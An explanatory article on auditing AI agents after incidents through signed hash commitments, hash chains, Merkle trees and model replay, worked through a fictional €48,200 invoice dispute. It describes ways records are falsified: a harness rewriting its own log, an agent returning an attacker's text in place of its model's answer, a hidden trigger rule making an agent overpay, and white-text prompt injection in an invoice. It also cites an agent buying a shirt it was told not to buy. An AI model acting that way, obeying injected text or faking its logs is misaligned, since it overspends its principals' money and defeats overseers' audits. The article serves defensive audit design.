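# Verifying an AI agent's past inputs with signed hash commitments and replay

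## What is to be verified, and the tools it takes

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its actions. Companies now let agents place orders, answer mail and move money. When an agent does damage, an investigator has to find out which instructions, documents and messages it was working from. In one family of protocols, the parties sign a short fingerprint of every input while the agent is running. The investigator later obtains the full input, checks it against the fingerprint, and reruns the model on it to see whether the output matches the record.

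Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent pays a €48,200 invoice that turns out to be false. The manufacturer, which is the agent's operator, opens its log and points to a message from the supplier that announces a new bank account and asks for same-day payment. The supplier denies having sent it. Each side wrote its own records. Asking the agent does not help, because its model keeps no memory of the call.

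Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a consumer version of the problem, in which an agent told to find a shirt but not buy it buys it anyway. The retailer can show the order, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate without connecting the charge to the task. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Such a log would settle little in the invoice case, because everyone agrees that the agent paid and the dispute is over what input it received.

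### Three questions in one dispute

Three questions need separate answers: what the supplier sent, what reached the model, and whether the declared model, the one the operator says it was running, produced the recorded output from that material. The supplier may have sent an ordinary invoice that the operator's software then corrupted. An intruder may have planted the message in the manufacturer's mailbox, in which case the supplier and operator are both telling the truth. Or the genuine invoice may have reached the model intact, but a cheaper model than the declared one got the account number wrong.

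A signature does not show which model produced an output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a design for auditable agents, states that "signing proves attribution, not computational fidelity". An agent with valid credentials can run a model other than the declared one and sign the result, and every signature check will pass. Where special hardware is not available, Zhou proposes replay, which means running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. A dishonest agent could still record an invented input that makes its output look reasonable, so Zhou has the sender sign the input as well. The receiving agent then cannot swap the input without breaking the sender's signature.

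The argument works for what the supplier sent, but it covers less of what reached the model, because Zhou treats the message the sender signed as the input the receiver processed. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, calls tools and usually writes the log. A signed message is only one part of the input the harness assembles.

### How a context comes together and disappears

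The context is the exact sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model receives at one call. The purchasing agent's context starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, perhaps including a rule that a human must approve any change of bank details. Tool definitions follow, describing the functions the model may ask the harness to run, such as one that makes a payment. Messages from people and other agents come after that, along with retrieved documents, such as the supplier's contract, and tool results, such as the text returned by a lookup in the supplier database. The harness may interleave these parts in many ways. Zhou points out that tool definitions and user content are indistinguishable as token sequences inside the model. A sentence in an invoice arrives in the same form as a rule from the operator, which is a large part of why a false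 invoice can steer an agent.

Some of the sequence does not come from the operator. According to Anthropic's *Define tools* documentation, the company's API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the operator's own system prompt, and adds formatting instructions. An operator that honestly logs every request it submits therefore still doesn't have the exact context. A context can also contain a false history, because developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. A harness could insert a message in the model's voice saying that the supplier had confirmed the new account by telephone, and the model would continue from there.

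Agents that run for hours or days also drop material from their context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the size limit and a new context starts from the summary. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the new context also includes the five most recently accessed files. Harnesses may clear old tool results, and subordinate agents may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. If the supplier's message arrived on Monday and the payment went out on Thursday, the model call that made the payment may have had only one sentence about the message in its context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore treats context assembly as a separate audit point at which to record hashes of rule files, tool schemas and recalled memories.

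After the call, the sequence is gone unless somebody stored it. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, so the caller sends the whole history with each request and can change it between requests. A beta feature lets the service keep the conversation for up to an hour after its last use, but disputes over invoices tend to start later than that.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same string. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits. In hexadecimal, its output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its output for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some different inputs must share a hash, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find two such inputs. For SHA-256, a generic search would take around 2<sup>128</sup>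 attempts. Settling the dispute requires collision resistance, because a supplier who could construct two invoices with the same hash, one for €4,820 and one for €48,200, could send the larger one and later present the smaller one as the original.

To create a digital signature, the holder of a private key uses it to compute a value from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key signed that message. If the supplier signs the hash of its message, the manufacturer can prove the message's origin to a court without the supplier's help. The check shows only that somebody used the private key, since a thief with a copy of it can produce equally valid signatures.

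Signatures can also become easier to forge over time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it is unclear whether any signature schemes are affected, but it excludes the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports separate work by Anthropic that weakens the mathematics behind one of those standards, the signature scheme ML-DSA, though without a practical break. None of this invalidates existing signed logs, but a record that has to stand up in ten years should state which algorithm signed it, and it helps to have outside proof that the signature existed before anyone could forge one.

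A commitment, as these protocols use the word, is a hash of some content, fixed at a given time, against which someone can later check that content. Cryptographers ask two things of it. Binding means that whoever made the commitment cannot later open it to different content, and collision resistance supplies that. Hiding means that the commitment gives away nothing about the content before disclosure, and a bare hash does not supply that. Take a payment notice with fixed wording in which only the amount is unknown. Between €0.01 and €99,999.99 there are about ten million possibilities, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in seconds and see which one matches. The standard repair is to mix in a long random value *r* and publish

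*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *m* is the content, H the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The committing party keeps *r* with the original content and discloses both together. Zhou presents a ledger of plain SHA-256 hashes as protecting privacy. For long, unpredictable documents that is true enough in practice, but it fails for a short approval or a form letter.

A commitment protects a single item. To protect the order of many items, each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it, which makes a hash chain. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. An operator who controls the whole log and its signing key can hide the edit by recomputing every entry from 40 onwards. Outsiders can detect this only if they hold the original hash of entry 40 or any later entry. An anchor is a copy of such a hash, kept by a party that nobody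 in the dispute can force to change it.

A Merkle tree lets a party prove that one entry belongs to a large batch without revealing the rest. The log-keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. To show that the supplier's message was among 1,024 entries, the manufacturer discloses the message and the ten neighbouring hashes (320 bytes in total) along its path to the root. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain, which records the order of events, with Merkle trees over batches of them.

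A timestamp is evidence that a hash existed by a given time. For example, a timestamping authority can sign the hash together with "3 March 2026, 09:14 UTC". The hashed content may be much older than the timestamp. The operator's own log can also record a time, but that time is only the operator's claim.

### What a second run of the model needs

Language models work on tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, each with a number. Changing a single character of the text, such as adding a space, can change the sequence of numbers. In each forward pass, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the next pass. A 300-token answer takes about 300 passes, so an early difference can affect every later token.

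Temperature governs the picking. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

Suppose the model can choose between only two tokens, "pay" with a score of 2 and "hold" with a score of 1. "Pay" has a probability of 73 per cent at temperature 1 and 88 per cent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At other temperatures, it draws a number between 0 and 1 from a generator whose whole sequence is determined by a starting value, the random seed. Suppose the software selects "pay" when the draw is below the probability of "pay". If the draw is 0.80, the same model with the same context holds the invoice at temperature 1 and pays it at temperature 0.5. An investigator who lacks the temperature or the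 seed may therefore get a different action and be unable to tell whether the difference is meaningful.

Zhou recommends temperature 0 and fixed seeds where a deployment must allow replay, and stores the seed, the model version and a hash of the tool configuration with each interaction. *Proof of Execution* (2026), another design for verifiable agents, adds snapshots of policy and memory, software dependencies and every input captured from outside. Even then, outputs may still differ because of the hardware, as a later section explains. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) limits its guarantee for agents to what the log captured at the time of the action and does not cover re-execution.

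### Who might falsify what

The sender, here the supplier, may want to deny having sent a message or to replace it with a milder version. A signature made at the time of sending prevents both, but most business mail arrives unsigned and lacks this protection.

The operator has more ways to falsify the record. It can invent an outside instruction to explain its own agent's mistake, delete a warning that the agent received and ignored, or add an approval rule that was missing from the system prompt when the agent ran. Bindschaedler and colleagues design for the case in which the operator has an incentive to rewrite the record. Most operators could do so easily. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the harness is the only writer of the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that even with an append-only log, an operator that runs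 the log within its own domain must still be trusted.

Where another company hosts the model, that company is also a party to consider, because it may have served a cheaper or altered model under the declared name. Replay would then fail even if the operator kept honest records. Intruders are another threat. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over the machine running the agent and then edits, deletes or reorders entries, or shows different histories to different verifiers. Their system can expose tampering with entries from before the break-in, but it can't show whether later entries are true, because the attacker is then writing the log.

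Two parties may also collude. If the supplier and the manufacturer both sign a false message to claim on the manufacturer's insurance, every signature is valid. Signatures from both ends protect each party against the other but give the insurer very little protection. The verifier, who checks afterwards, may not be neutral either. An insurer's expert might prefer to find a doctored log, which is a reason to want checks that someone else can repeat from the same material.

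### What a matching hash shows

The verifier obtains the original content, computes its hash, and compares the result with the recorded hash. A match shows that the content is, bit for bit, what somebody committed to. With a trustworthy timestamp, it also shows that the content existed by that date. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* calls this an existence and integrity proof, and it proves nothing beyond those two properties.

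Verification here does not cover whether an input is true, because a forged invoice can be hashed just like a genuine one. It also does not cover whether the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows that an event the agent leaves out can produce the same log as an event that never happened, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. Nor does a hash of the supplier's nine-page invoice show how much of it the model received, since the hash is the same whether the harness passed on all nine pages, only the first, or none.

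## The procedure in five steps

Zhou assembles these tools into a procedure for use after an incident, the forensic reconstruction protocol. The investigator

1. finds the chain of interactions that led to the damage,
2. checks the signatures and the hash chain of the log,
3. asks for the original content and checks it against the recorded commitments,
4. checks the certificate each agent held at the time, and
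5. replays every agent that has promised reproducible output.

Zhou spends one sentence on these steps. Whether they work depends on what the record holds and who signed it.

### What the record holds

Each record covers one interaction, meaning a message from a sender to a receiver and what the receiver produced in response. The table lists the fields, with invented values for the invoice dispute. It shortens the SHA-256 hashes from 64 hexadecimal characters to four.

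| Field | Content | Value for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| *seq* | position in the log | 212 |
| *t* | time | 3 March 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| *a*<sub>send</sub>, *a*<sub>recv</sub> | sender and receiver | supplier, purchasing agent |
| *ch*<sub>send</sub>, *ch*<sub>recv</sub> | hashes of their certificates | a1f0, 5d92 |
| *η*<sub>in</sub> | hash of the input | 7c1e |
| *η*<sub>out</sub> | hash of the output | b803 |
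| *π* | seed, model version, hash of the tool configuration | 4417, v3.2, 90ae |
| *h*<sub>prev</sub> | hash of the previous record | 2e6b |
| *sig* | signature | supplier and purchasing agent |

The record contains no text from the message, and in Zhou's prototype it is about 250 bytes. It has no field for the temperature or other sampling settings, so an investigator has to look for those in the agent's certificate. It also has only one signature field, although the design relies on both parties signing. They cannot both sign the complete record when the message is sent, because it includes a hash of the output, which the receiver has not yet produced. An implementation could have the sender sign the input hash on sending and the receiver sign the complete record after responding. *AEP* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, uses a separate signed claim from each agent, and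 its ledger shows a link between them only if both claims are present.

### What each step involves

The investigator finds the chain by working backwards from the damage, here the bank transfer. Zhou's records do not list the earlier messages that prompted a given message. The field *h*<sub>prev</sub> points only to the log-keeper's previous record, which may concern a different order. The investigator therefore has to look for an earlier record whose output hash equals the current record's input hash, and that match fails if a harness has changed the text on the way, even by one line break. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), an audit design for groups of robots and software agents, requires every message to list, under its author's signature, the hashes of the messages it acts on. The signature prevents an agent from later denying what it listed, but the agent can still leave messages off the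 list.

Checking the signatures and the hash chain shows whether anyone has edited the log since. Zhou argues that a forger who altered record 212 would have to re-sign every later record, which takes the keys of all the later senders. This protects the invoice less well, because most of those senders are the manufacturer's own agents and the manufacturer controls their keys. It could re-sign their records itself, up to the next record that an outsider signed. An intact chain also does not show that the entries were true when they were written. *Hearsay* made a harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, and the hash chain verified on all 28.

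The investigator can ask the sender, the receiver or both for the content. The investigator doesn't need to judge which party is more trustworthy, because they accept only text whose hash matches the signed one. Zhou has the investigator ask the sender, so that a receiver under suspicion isn't involved.

An agent's certificate is a signed statement of its public key, its model and version, its tools, the limits on what it may delegate, how reproducible its output is, and the dates for which it is valid. The investigator follows the signatures up to a root issuer that the parties trust, then compares the model version and tool hash in the record with those in the certificate. An agent that had acquired a second payment tool would fail this comparison. Zhou puts this step fourth, but the signature check depends on it because the certificates supply the public keys. If the supplier had revoked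 its key in February, a valid signature from 3 March would prove little. The comparison only checks one declaration against another. For closed models and tools, as Zhou acknowledges, the hash covers the public description, so a provider could change the underlying model or tool without changing the hash.

Replay uses the input from step 3, the seed from the record, and the remaining settings from the certificate. The certificate also specifies how to judge the result. If the agent has promised full reproducibility, any difference counts as a violation. If it has promised only statistical reproducibility, a similarity score must reach a threshold. If it has promised neither, the verdict is "inconclusive". Zhou also offers a zero-knowledge variant for parties who do not want the investigator to see their text.

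### Why the receiver cannot invent its input

Replay tests the receiver but depends on the receiver's input, so Zhou has the sender sign the hash of that input. Without the signature, the receiver could search afterwards for an input that makes the declared model produce the recorded output. This search is short with a language model, because a prompt telling it to repeat a certain payment order will usually work.

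Once the sender has signed a message's hash, the receiver can replace the message with an invented one only if the two have the same hash or the sender signs again. Collision resistance rules out a matching hash. Replay therefore relies on a signature the receiver does not control, so the argument is not circular.

Whether the hash and signature checks show that an input is genuine depends on the sender. Zhou's threat model assumes that people and organisations are honest, so the hash they sign is the hash of the true input. The same is true of an honest agent. A compromised agent can sign whatever the receiver wants, so the pair can present an invented input that passes both checks. Zhou concedes this, but replies that the design does not claim end-to-end verification beyond a compromised agent.

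Collusion between two agents is easier to catch than this reply suggests. Suppose an honest manager signs instructions to a planning agent, which then conspires with the purchasing agent to invent a message. The log has to show that message as the planning agent's output, but an investigator who replays the planning agent on the manager's instructions should get a different output. In general, an investigator can expose the lie by tracing the messages back to the first honest sender, provided they have all the records back to that point and can replay the agents in between.

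The problem is worse with companies than Zhou's cases suggest, because the threat model assumes organisations are honest, and the sender of the disputed message is an organisation with €48,200 at stake. A dishonest supplier acting alone could sign the hash of a harmless message and send a different one. The receiver's signature protects against this if the receiver hashes the message that arrived before countersigning and refuses to sign when the two hashes differ. It offers no protection if the supplier and manufacturer collude, since neither would refuse to sign the wrong hash.

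The argument also covers only inputs that came from somebody else. The manufacturer is both sender and receiver of the system prompt, the lookup in the supplier database and the agent's notes from last week. A manufacturer that wanted to explain a strange payment could log an invented lookup result at the time, alongside a genuine message from the supplier. Replay with both inputs could then pass.

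### The invoice dispute with an honest supplier

Suppose the supplier is telling the truth. On 3 March it sent an ordinary invoice for €4,820, payable to its usual account, and signed the hash 7c1e. Someone at the manufacturer had the harness order a payment of €48,200 to a different account, and later wrote the message about new bank details to cover it up.

The investigator traces the bank transfer to record 213, in which the purchasing agent sends a payment order to the payment service. The input hash in record 213 is b803, which is also the output hash in record 212. Record 212 lists the supplier as its sender, so the chain runs from the supplier through the purchasing agent to the bank. Both signatures on record 212 are valid, and its hash matches the value stored in record 213.

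The manufacturer now hands over the message about the new bank account. Its hash is e40d, but the hash in the record is 7c1e. The supplier hands over its invoice for €4,820, which does hash to 7c1e. So the supplier signed the ordinary invoice, and the purchasing agent acknowledged it. The manufacturer could still claim that the other message came by ordinary email and never entered the log. But then it would have no supplier signature for that message, and would have to explain why its agent acted on a message it hadn't recorded.

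The agent's certificate, with hash 5d92, was valid on 3 March. Its model version (v3.2) and tool hash (90ae) match those in the record, and it guarantees full reproducibility. For the replay, the investigator also needs the system prompt and the result of the database lookup, which the manufacturer logged under its own signature alone and now discloses. Given these two inputs, the invoice, and seed 4417, model v3.2 orders a payment of €4,820 to the usual account. The hash of that order is 16fa, but the hash of the recorded output is b803, so the verdict is "violation".

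The replay does not identify the cause. A different model may have been running, the harness may have altered the invoice before the model saw it, the model may have received another input, or somebody may have typed the order by hand. Which of these happened hardly matters to the dispute between the two companies, because they are all on the manufacturer's side. But an engineer who has to repair the agent, or a manufacturer that suspects its model provider, still needs to find the cause.

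The earlier steps would give different results if events had been different. If the supplier had sent and signed the message about the new account, the record would hold e40d, the manufacturer's copy would match it, and the supplier could only claim that somebody had stolen its key. If an intruder without the key had planted the message in the manufacturer's mailbox, the record would have no valid signature from the supplier, and the investigation of what the supplier sent would stop at step 2.

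### The same dispute with collusion

Suppose a manager at each company agrees in February to defraud the manufacturer's insurer. The supplier writes the message about the new account, which the managers control, and signs the message's hash, e40d. The purchasing agent receives the message, countersigns and pays €48,200. The supplier then says that an intruder must have used its key, and the manufacturer claims the loss on its insurance.

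The insurer's expert finds the same chain of two records, with valid signatures and matching hashes. Both companies produce the same message, and its hash is e40d. The certificate is valid. Given the message and seed 4417, model v3.2 orders a payment of €48,200 to the new account, as recorded. All five steps correctly succeed, because everything in the log happened. The supplier's story about the intruder is false, but the procedure does not check it.

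Collusion after the event is harder. Suppose the agent made the payment because the manufacturer was careless, and a month later a friendly supplier agrees to claim falsely that it sent a suitable message. The manufacturer and supplier then have to replace record 212 and rebuild every record after it. They also need a message that leads model v3.2 to produce exactly the recorded order, although they can try as many wordings and seeds as they like. An outside copy of any later hash would reveal that the log had been rebuilt.

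Du and Chen describe a subtler trick that needs neither a forged message nor the victim's cooperation. An insider runs an agent under the rule "if the victim's message is present, issue the harmful command and cite it; otherwise behave". The victim's message then does cause the harm. All the signatures are valid, and an exact replay without the message confirms that the harm would not have occurred. In the invoice case, a line hidden in the purchasing agent's instructions could make it pay ten times the amount whenever this particular supplier writes. Du and Chen conclude that no record can prevent this. They therefore distinguish causing harm from being at fault for it, and find a party at fault only if its own signed conduct broke a duty set beforehand. Sending an ordinary invoice breaks no such duty, so the supplier would be a cause of the payment but not at fault.

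Zhou's experiments include seven staged attacks on a pipeline of five agents with real model calls, and the system detected all seven. Only one attack required replay to detect. In that attack, an agent with a correct certificate returned the attacker's text instead of its model's answer, and rerunning the model on the stored input gave a completely different output. The experiments do not include a dispute like the invoice one. The closest attack, shifting blame to another party, appears only in the automated unit tests, which Zhou says check that the algorithms are correct and do not test resistance to real attackers. Verifying 100,000 log records took only 3.46 seconds on a laptop processor.

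### Chains of agents

Many tasks pass through several agents, and a gap anywhere along the way limits what an investigator can trace. Zhou expresses this with two numbers. Let *v*<sub>0</sub> be the person or organisation that starts the task, and *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v<sub>n</sub>* the agents that handle it in turn. The chain verifiability depth is the position of the first agent that makes no reproducibility promise:

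CVD = min { *j* ≥ 1 : *v<sub>j</sub>* promises no reproducibility }.

The chain auditability depth is the position of the first agent whose input is missing from the log:

CAD = min { *j* ≥ 1 : the log has no record of *v*<sub>*j*−1</sub> → *v<sub>j</sub>* }.

If there is no such agent, the depth is *n*. The effective depth of the chain is min(CVD, CAD), because replay requires both a reproducible model and an authenticated input.

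For example, a purchasing manager might use five agents. The log is missing the message from the supplier-search agent to the contract agent, and the purchasing agent's model is too erratic for anyone to promise how it will behave.

| Agent | Record of its input | Reproducibility promise | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | present | full | input and replay |
| 2, supplier search | present | full | input and replay |
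| 3, contract | missing | full | only the message it passed on |
| 4, purchasing | present | none | input |
| 5, payment | present | full | input and replay |

Here CVD is 4 and CAD is 3, so the effective depth is 3. If somebody finds the missing record, CAD rises to 5 and the effective depth rises to 4. Replacing the purchasing agent's model with a reproducible one would raise CVD to 5, but the effective depth would stay at 3 while the record is missing.

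Under these definitions, chains with different gaps can have the same CVD. If only the payment agent, at position 5, lacked a promise, CVD would be 5, the same as for a chain with no gaps. A depth of 3 can mean either that nobody knows what agent 3 received or that its input is on record and only its output is untested. An investigator would do better to report where the gaps are than to report the minimum.

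Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem states that if CVD is *k*, with *k* smaller than *n*, nobody can verify that the output of any agent after *v<sub>k</sub>* comes from a legitimate chain of computation starting at *v*<sub>0</sub>. This holds even if all the later agents are fully reproducible. The proof is that agent *v<sub>k</sub>* may have run any model, so its output may differ from what its declared model would have produced, and every later agent may have correctly processed the wrong input.

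The theorem is right about where content came from, but checking can still be useful after agent 4. The purchasing agent signed the message that the payment agent received. An investigator can check that message against its hash and replay the payment agent on it, and Zhou accepts in the proof that this replay is sound. If the message contained the right account number and the payment agent used a wrong one, the payment agent is at fault, whatever happened upstream. If the payment agent followed the message, the investigator turns to the purchasing agent.

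For missing records, Zhou also argues by induction that replay of all the later agents "inherits the same gap". This is again true of where their inputs came from, but only agent 3 becomes impossible to replay. The record of what agent 5 received still exists. An investigator who took an effective depth of 3 to mean that no later agent was worth testing would skip the payment agent, which moved the money.

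Outsiders have less reason to trust such local checks. In this example, one company runs all five agents and probably holds all five keys, so when the purchasing agent signs a message to the payment agent, the company is in effect signing a message to itself. That is enough for an internal inquiry into which agent went wrong. In a dispute with the supplier, the signatures that matter are those on messages between the two companies.

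Based on the theorem, Zhou recommends putting the models with the most repeatable output in the middle of the chain or, where that is impossible, adding a checkpoint such as human approval or trusted hardware. For example, a manager who reads and signs the purchasing agent's order gives the payment agent a trustworthy starting point.

### PeerReview and accountable virtual machines

The combination of signed message logs and replay is considerably older than AI agents. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed it for networks of computers with different owners, and tried it on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email system and a multicast system. Each computer, or node, logs all the messages it sends and receives. The hash of entry *k* is

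*h<sub>k</sub>* = H(*h*<sub>*k*−1</sub> ‖ *s<sub>k</sub>* ‖ *t<sub>k</sub>* ‖ H(*c<sub>k</sub>*)),

where *s<sub>k</sub>* is a sequence number, *t<sub>k</sub>* the type of entry (such as "sent" or "received") and *c<sub>k</sub>* its content.

To send a message, a node logs it, signs the sequence number and the new hash, and attaches the signature and the previous hash to the message. The receiver recomputes the hash, logs the message together with the sender's signature, and returns an acknowledgement signed in the same way. Each side now holds the other's signature on a log entry for that message. A node cannot log a message it never received, because it would lack the sender's signature. Each side signs its own entry separately, so the question of signing order that Zhou's record leaves open does not arise. The hash in a signature depends on all the entries before it, so each message also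 commits its sender to everything in its log up to that point. Under such a scheme, the supplier would have received a signed hash of the manufacturer's log on 3 March.

Other nodes act as witnesses. They periodically fetch a node's log, replay the logged inputs on a trusted copy of the software the node is supposed to run (the reference implementation), and compare the outputs with those in the log. Haeberlen and colleagues require correct nodes to be deterministic, so any difference proves a fault, and the witness can show the proof to anyone. If a node fails to acknowledge a message or refuses to produce its log, the others suspect it until it complies and can stop dealing with it in the meantime. Zhou's five steps include no such pressure on a party that declines to disclose content.

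PeerReview does not solve collusion either. In one of its examples, a node requests a second share of a resource without returning the first, and the only node that could notice does not report it. Haeberlen and colleagues consider faults that no correct node can observe to be of little practical relevance, because the faulty nodes appear to behave correctly. Such faults might still matter to an insurer who has to pay for what two companies did between themselves.

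Three years later, *Accountable Virtual Machines*, by Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, extended the method to work without seeing or changing the software's source code. Alice depends on a program that runs on Bob's computer. Bob runs it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and a monitor underneath logs the network messages and anything unpredictable that could affect the run, such as the exact timing of interrupts. Alice checks the log against the signed hashes she has collected from Bob's messages, then replays it on her own copy of the virtual machine. She does not have to trust the monitor, because an altered log would no longer match the signed hashes, and if Bob tampered with the program in a way that affected its messages, no correct run would produce the logged messages.

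This log records each incoming message twice, when it arrives from the network and when the program reads it, and the audit compares the two entries. If the monitor accepted a genuine message and then passed on an altered one, Alice would find out. Zhou's record has no second entry for what the harness gave the model.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system by using it to detect cheating in Counterstrike, an online shooting game. They examined 26 cheats from the internet and found that all of them had to run inside the virtual machine, where replay would detect them. Four would be detectable no matter how a cheater implemented them. They tried four of the 26 in actual games, and replay failed for the cheaters and succeeded for the honest players. The frame rate fell by 13 per cent, and the compressed log grew by about 148 MB an hour. Replaying one 2,216-second log took 1,977 seconds,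 nearly as long as playing the game.

### When the replayed machine is a language model

Both systems count any discrepancy as a fault. Under that rule, honest operators of a language model would appear to be at fault, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers from the same input on different runs. Du and Chen get exact replay only with fixed weights and a deterministic setup, running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. For hosted models, they instead repeat the run several times and judge the results statistically.

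When a system uses deliberate randomness, logging the seed makes the draw repeatable, but an operator who chooses the seed can try many and log the one that gives the answer they want. The PeerReview project page at MPI-SWS, the Max Planck institute that developed the system, lists a 2009 follow-up by Backes, Druschel, Haeberlen and Unruh on randomised systems.

Alice also had her own copy of the software, but a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have the weights, and neither does its investigator. Often only the provider can run the reference implementation, and the provider may be one of the suspects.

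The biggest difference, though, is how much a successful replay rules out. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that an audit cannot verify inputs that do not come over the network, so a determined cheat could feed false mouse movements into the machine through its USB port. In a game the damage is limited, since no sequence of mouse movements lets a player keep firing after the ammunition has run out. A language model has hardly any such impossible outputs. For almost any payment order, some context will lead the model to produce it, so if the operator can invent even one part of the context, a successful replay may prove very little about the rest.

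Finally, the reference implementation defines what counts as correct, so if a program has a flaw, the replay reproduces it and the audit passes. The same applies when an agent is deceived. Suppose the supplier's invoice contains an instruction in white type on a white background to pay ten times the amount, and the model follows it. The declared model will follow it again in the replay, and the purchasing agent will pass the audit.

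## Recording and hashing the input

To make an agent's calls replayable, the operator must save each context at the time of the call, because it disappears afterwards. The operator must also hash the context in a form that someone else can reproduce years later.

### What a later replay needs

A language model receives its input as a sequence of token numbers. A chat template, which comes with the model, joins the system prompt, tool definitions and messages into one text, with markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. The tokenizer converts this text into token numbers. A new version of the template or the tokenizer can change the sequence even when every message stays the same. Some templates insert the current date, so replaying a March call in May would start from a different text.

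The most direct commitment is a hash of the token IDs. It identifies the exact context but does not show which tokens came from the supplier and which from the operator, so the harness should also hash each party's part separately.

| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Token sequence, or the exact text after templating | It is what the model read |
| System prompt and tool definitions | They steer the model, and outside senders never see them |
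| Each message, retrieved document and tool result | The source may have changed since, as with a supplier database |
| Earlier model output kept in the context | Every later token depends on it |
| Versions of the model, tokenizer and template | The same text can give other tokens or other scores |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | They decide which token the software picks |
| Limit on output length | A reply cut off at 500 tokens will not match one cut off at 800 |

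*DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, treats two runs as comparable only if they match on these hashes and settings, as well as on the provider, the turn limit and the version of the adapter that connects the agent to the test.

Existing designs record less than this. Zhou's record has one input hash and no field for the system prompt, the template or the assembled context. Bindschaedler and colleagues hash the retrieved documents but leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it may contain private material and providers may forbid logging it. That is reasonable for a log of actions, but if a harness feeds earlier reasoning back to the model, nobody can rebuild the later contexts from the log.

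When a provider hosts the model and adds its own text to the input, the operator can commit to the bytes of its request, but only the provider can commit to the tokens the model receives.

### Two honest copies of one message

Suppose the supplier sends a payment notice in JSON, a text format for structured data. The manufacturer's software reads it into a database and later writes it out again. Both copies contain the same instruction to pay José Vega €4,820, but their bytes differ.

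| Form | Supplier's copy | Manufacturer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| As stored | `{"payee":"José Vega","amount":4820}` (36 bytes) | `{"amount":4820.0,"payee":"José Vega"}` (39 bytes) |
| After sorting the fields and rewriting the number | `{"amount":4820,"payee":"José Vega"}` (36 bytes) | looks the same (37 bytes) |
| After normalising the Unicode as well | unchanged (36 bytes) | identical (36 bytes) |

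The extra byte in the second row comes from the letter é. The supplier's system stores it as one character (bytes c3 a9), and the manufacturer's stores it as an e followed by a separate accent (65 cc 81). An investigator who hashed the manufacturer's copy as stored would find a mismatch and might accuse an honest company of tampering.

A canonical encoding solves this by giving every copy of the same data the same bytes. The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* sorts the fields and fixes how to write numbers and text. It does not normalize Unicode, so Gao and Clark (2026), in *Same Data, Different Bytes*, first convert text to a standard form in which é is always one character. They also check that no number has changed, because JCS handles numbers as 64-bit floating point, which cannot represent every whole number above 2<sup>53</sup>. The account numbers 9007199254740992 and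 9007199254740993, for example, would get the same hash. Storing account numbers as text is simpler.

In Gao and Clark's test, agents running on six OpenAI and Anthropic models checked forwarded data against the owner's record. Agents with a checksum that ignored only differences in field order and spacing accepted a harmless re-encoding and answered correctly from it in 28.5 per cent of trials, compared with 98.8 per cent for agents with the canonical identifier. The canonical identifier also raised the rate at which agents rejected altered data on good evidence, from 93.8 to 97.4 per cent. Gao and Clark chose the re-encodings, so the rates in ordinary traffic may differ.

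Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a binary alternative to canonical JSON. The rules they cite fix the order of fields and the encoding of each number but do not normalise text, so Bindschaedler and colleagues overstate the benefit when they list Unicode variation among the problems it removes. The rules also allow the integer 4820 and the floating-point number 4820.0 to remain different values (19 12 d4 and f9 6c b5 in hexadecimal). McNally (2025), in *dCBOR*, notes that the CBOR standard leaves some important choices to the application developer, and proposes narrower rules.

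The record has to name its encoding, because two canonical encodings can turn the same data into different bytes. CBOR sorts fields by their encoded names, which begin with the length, so it puts "payee" before "amount", while canonical JSON puts "amount" first. *DFAH-Bench* hashes some of its data with a newline at the end and some without, so it does not compare hashes between the two sets.

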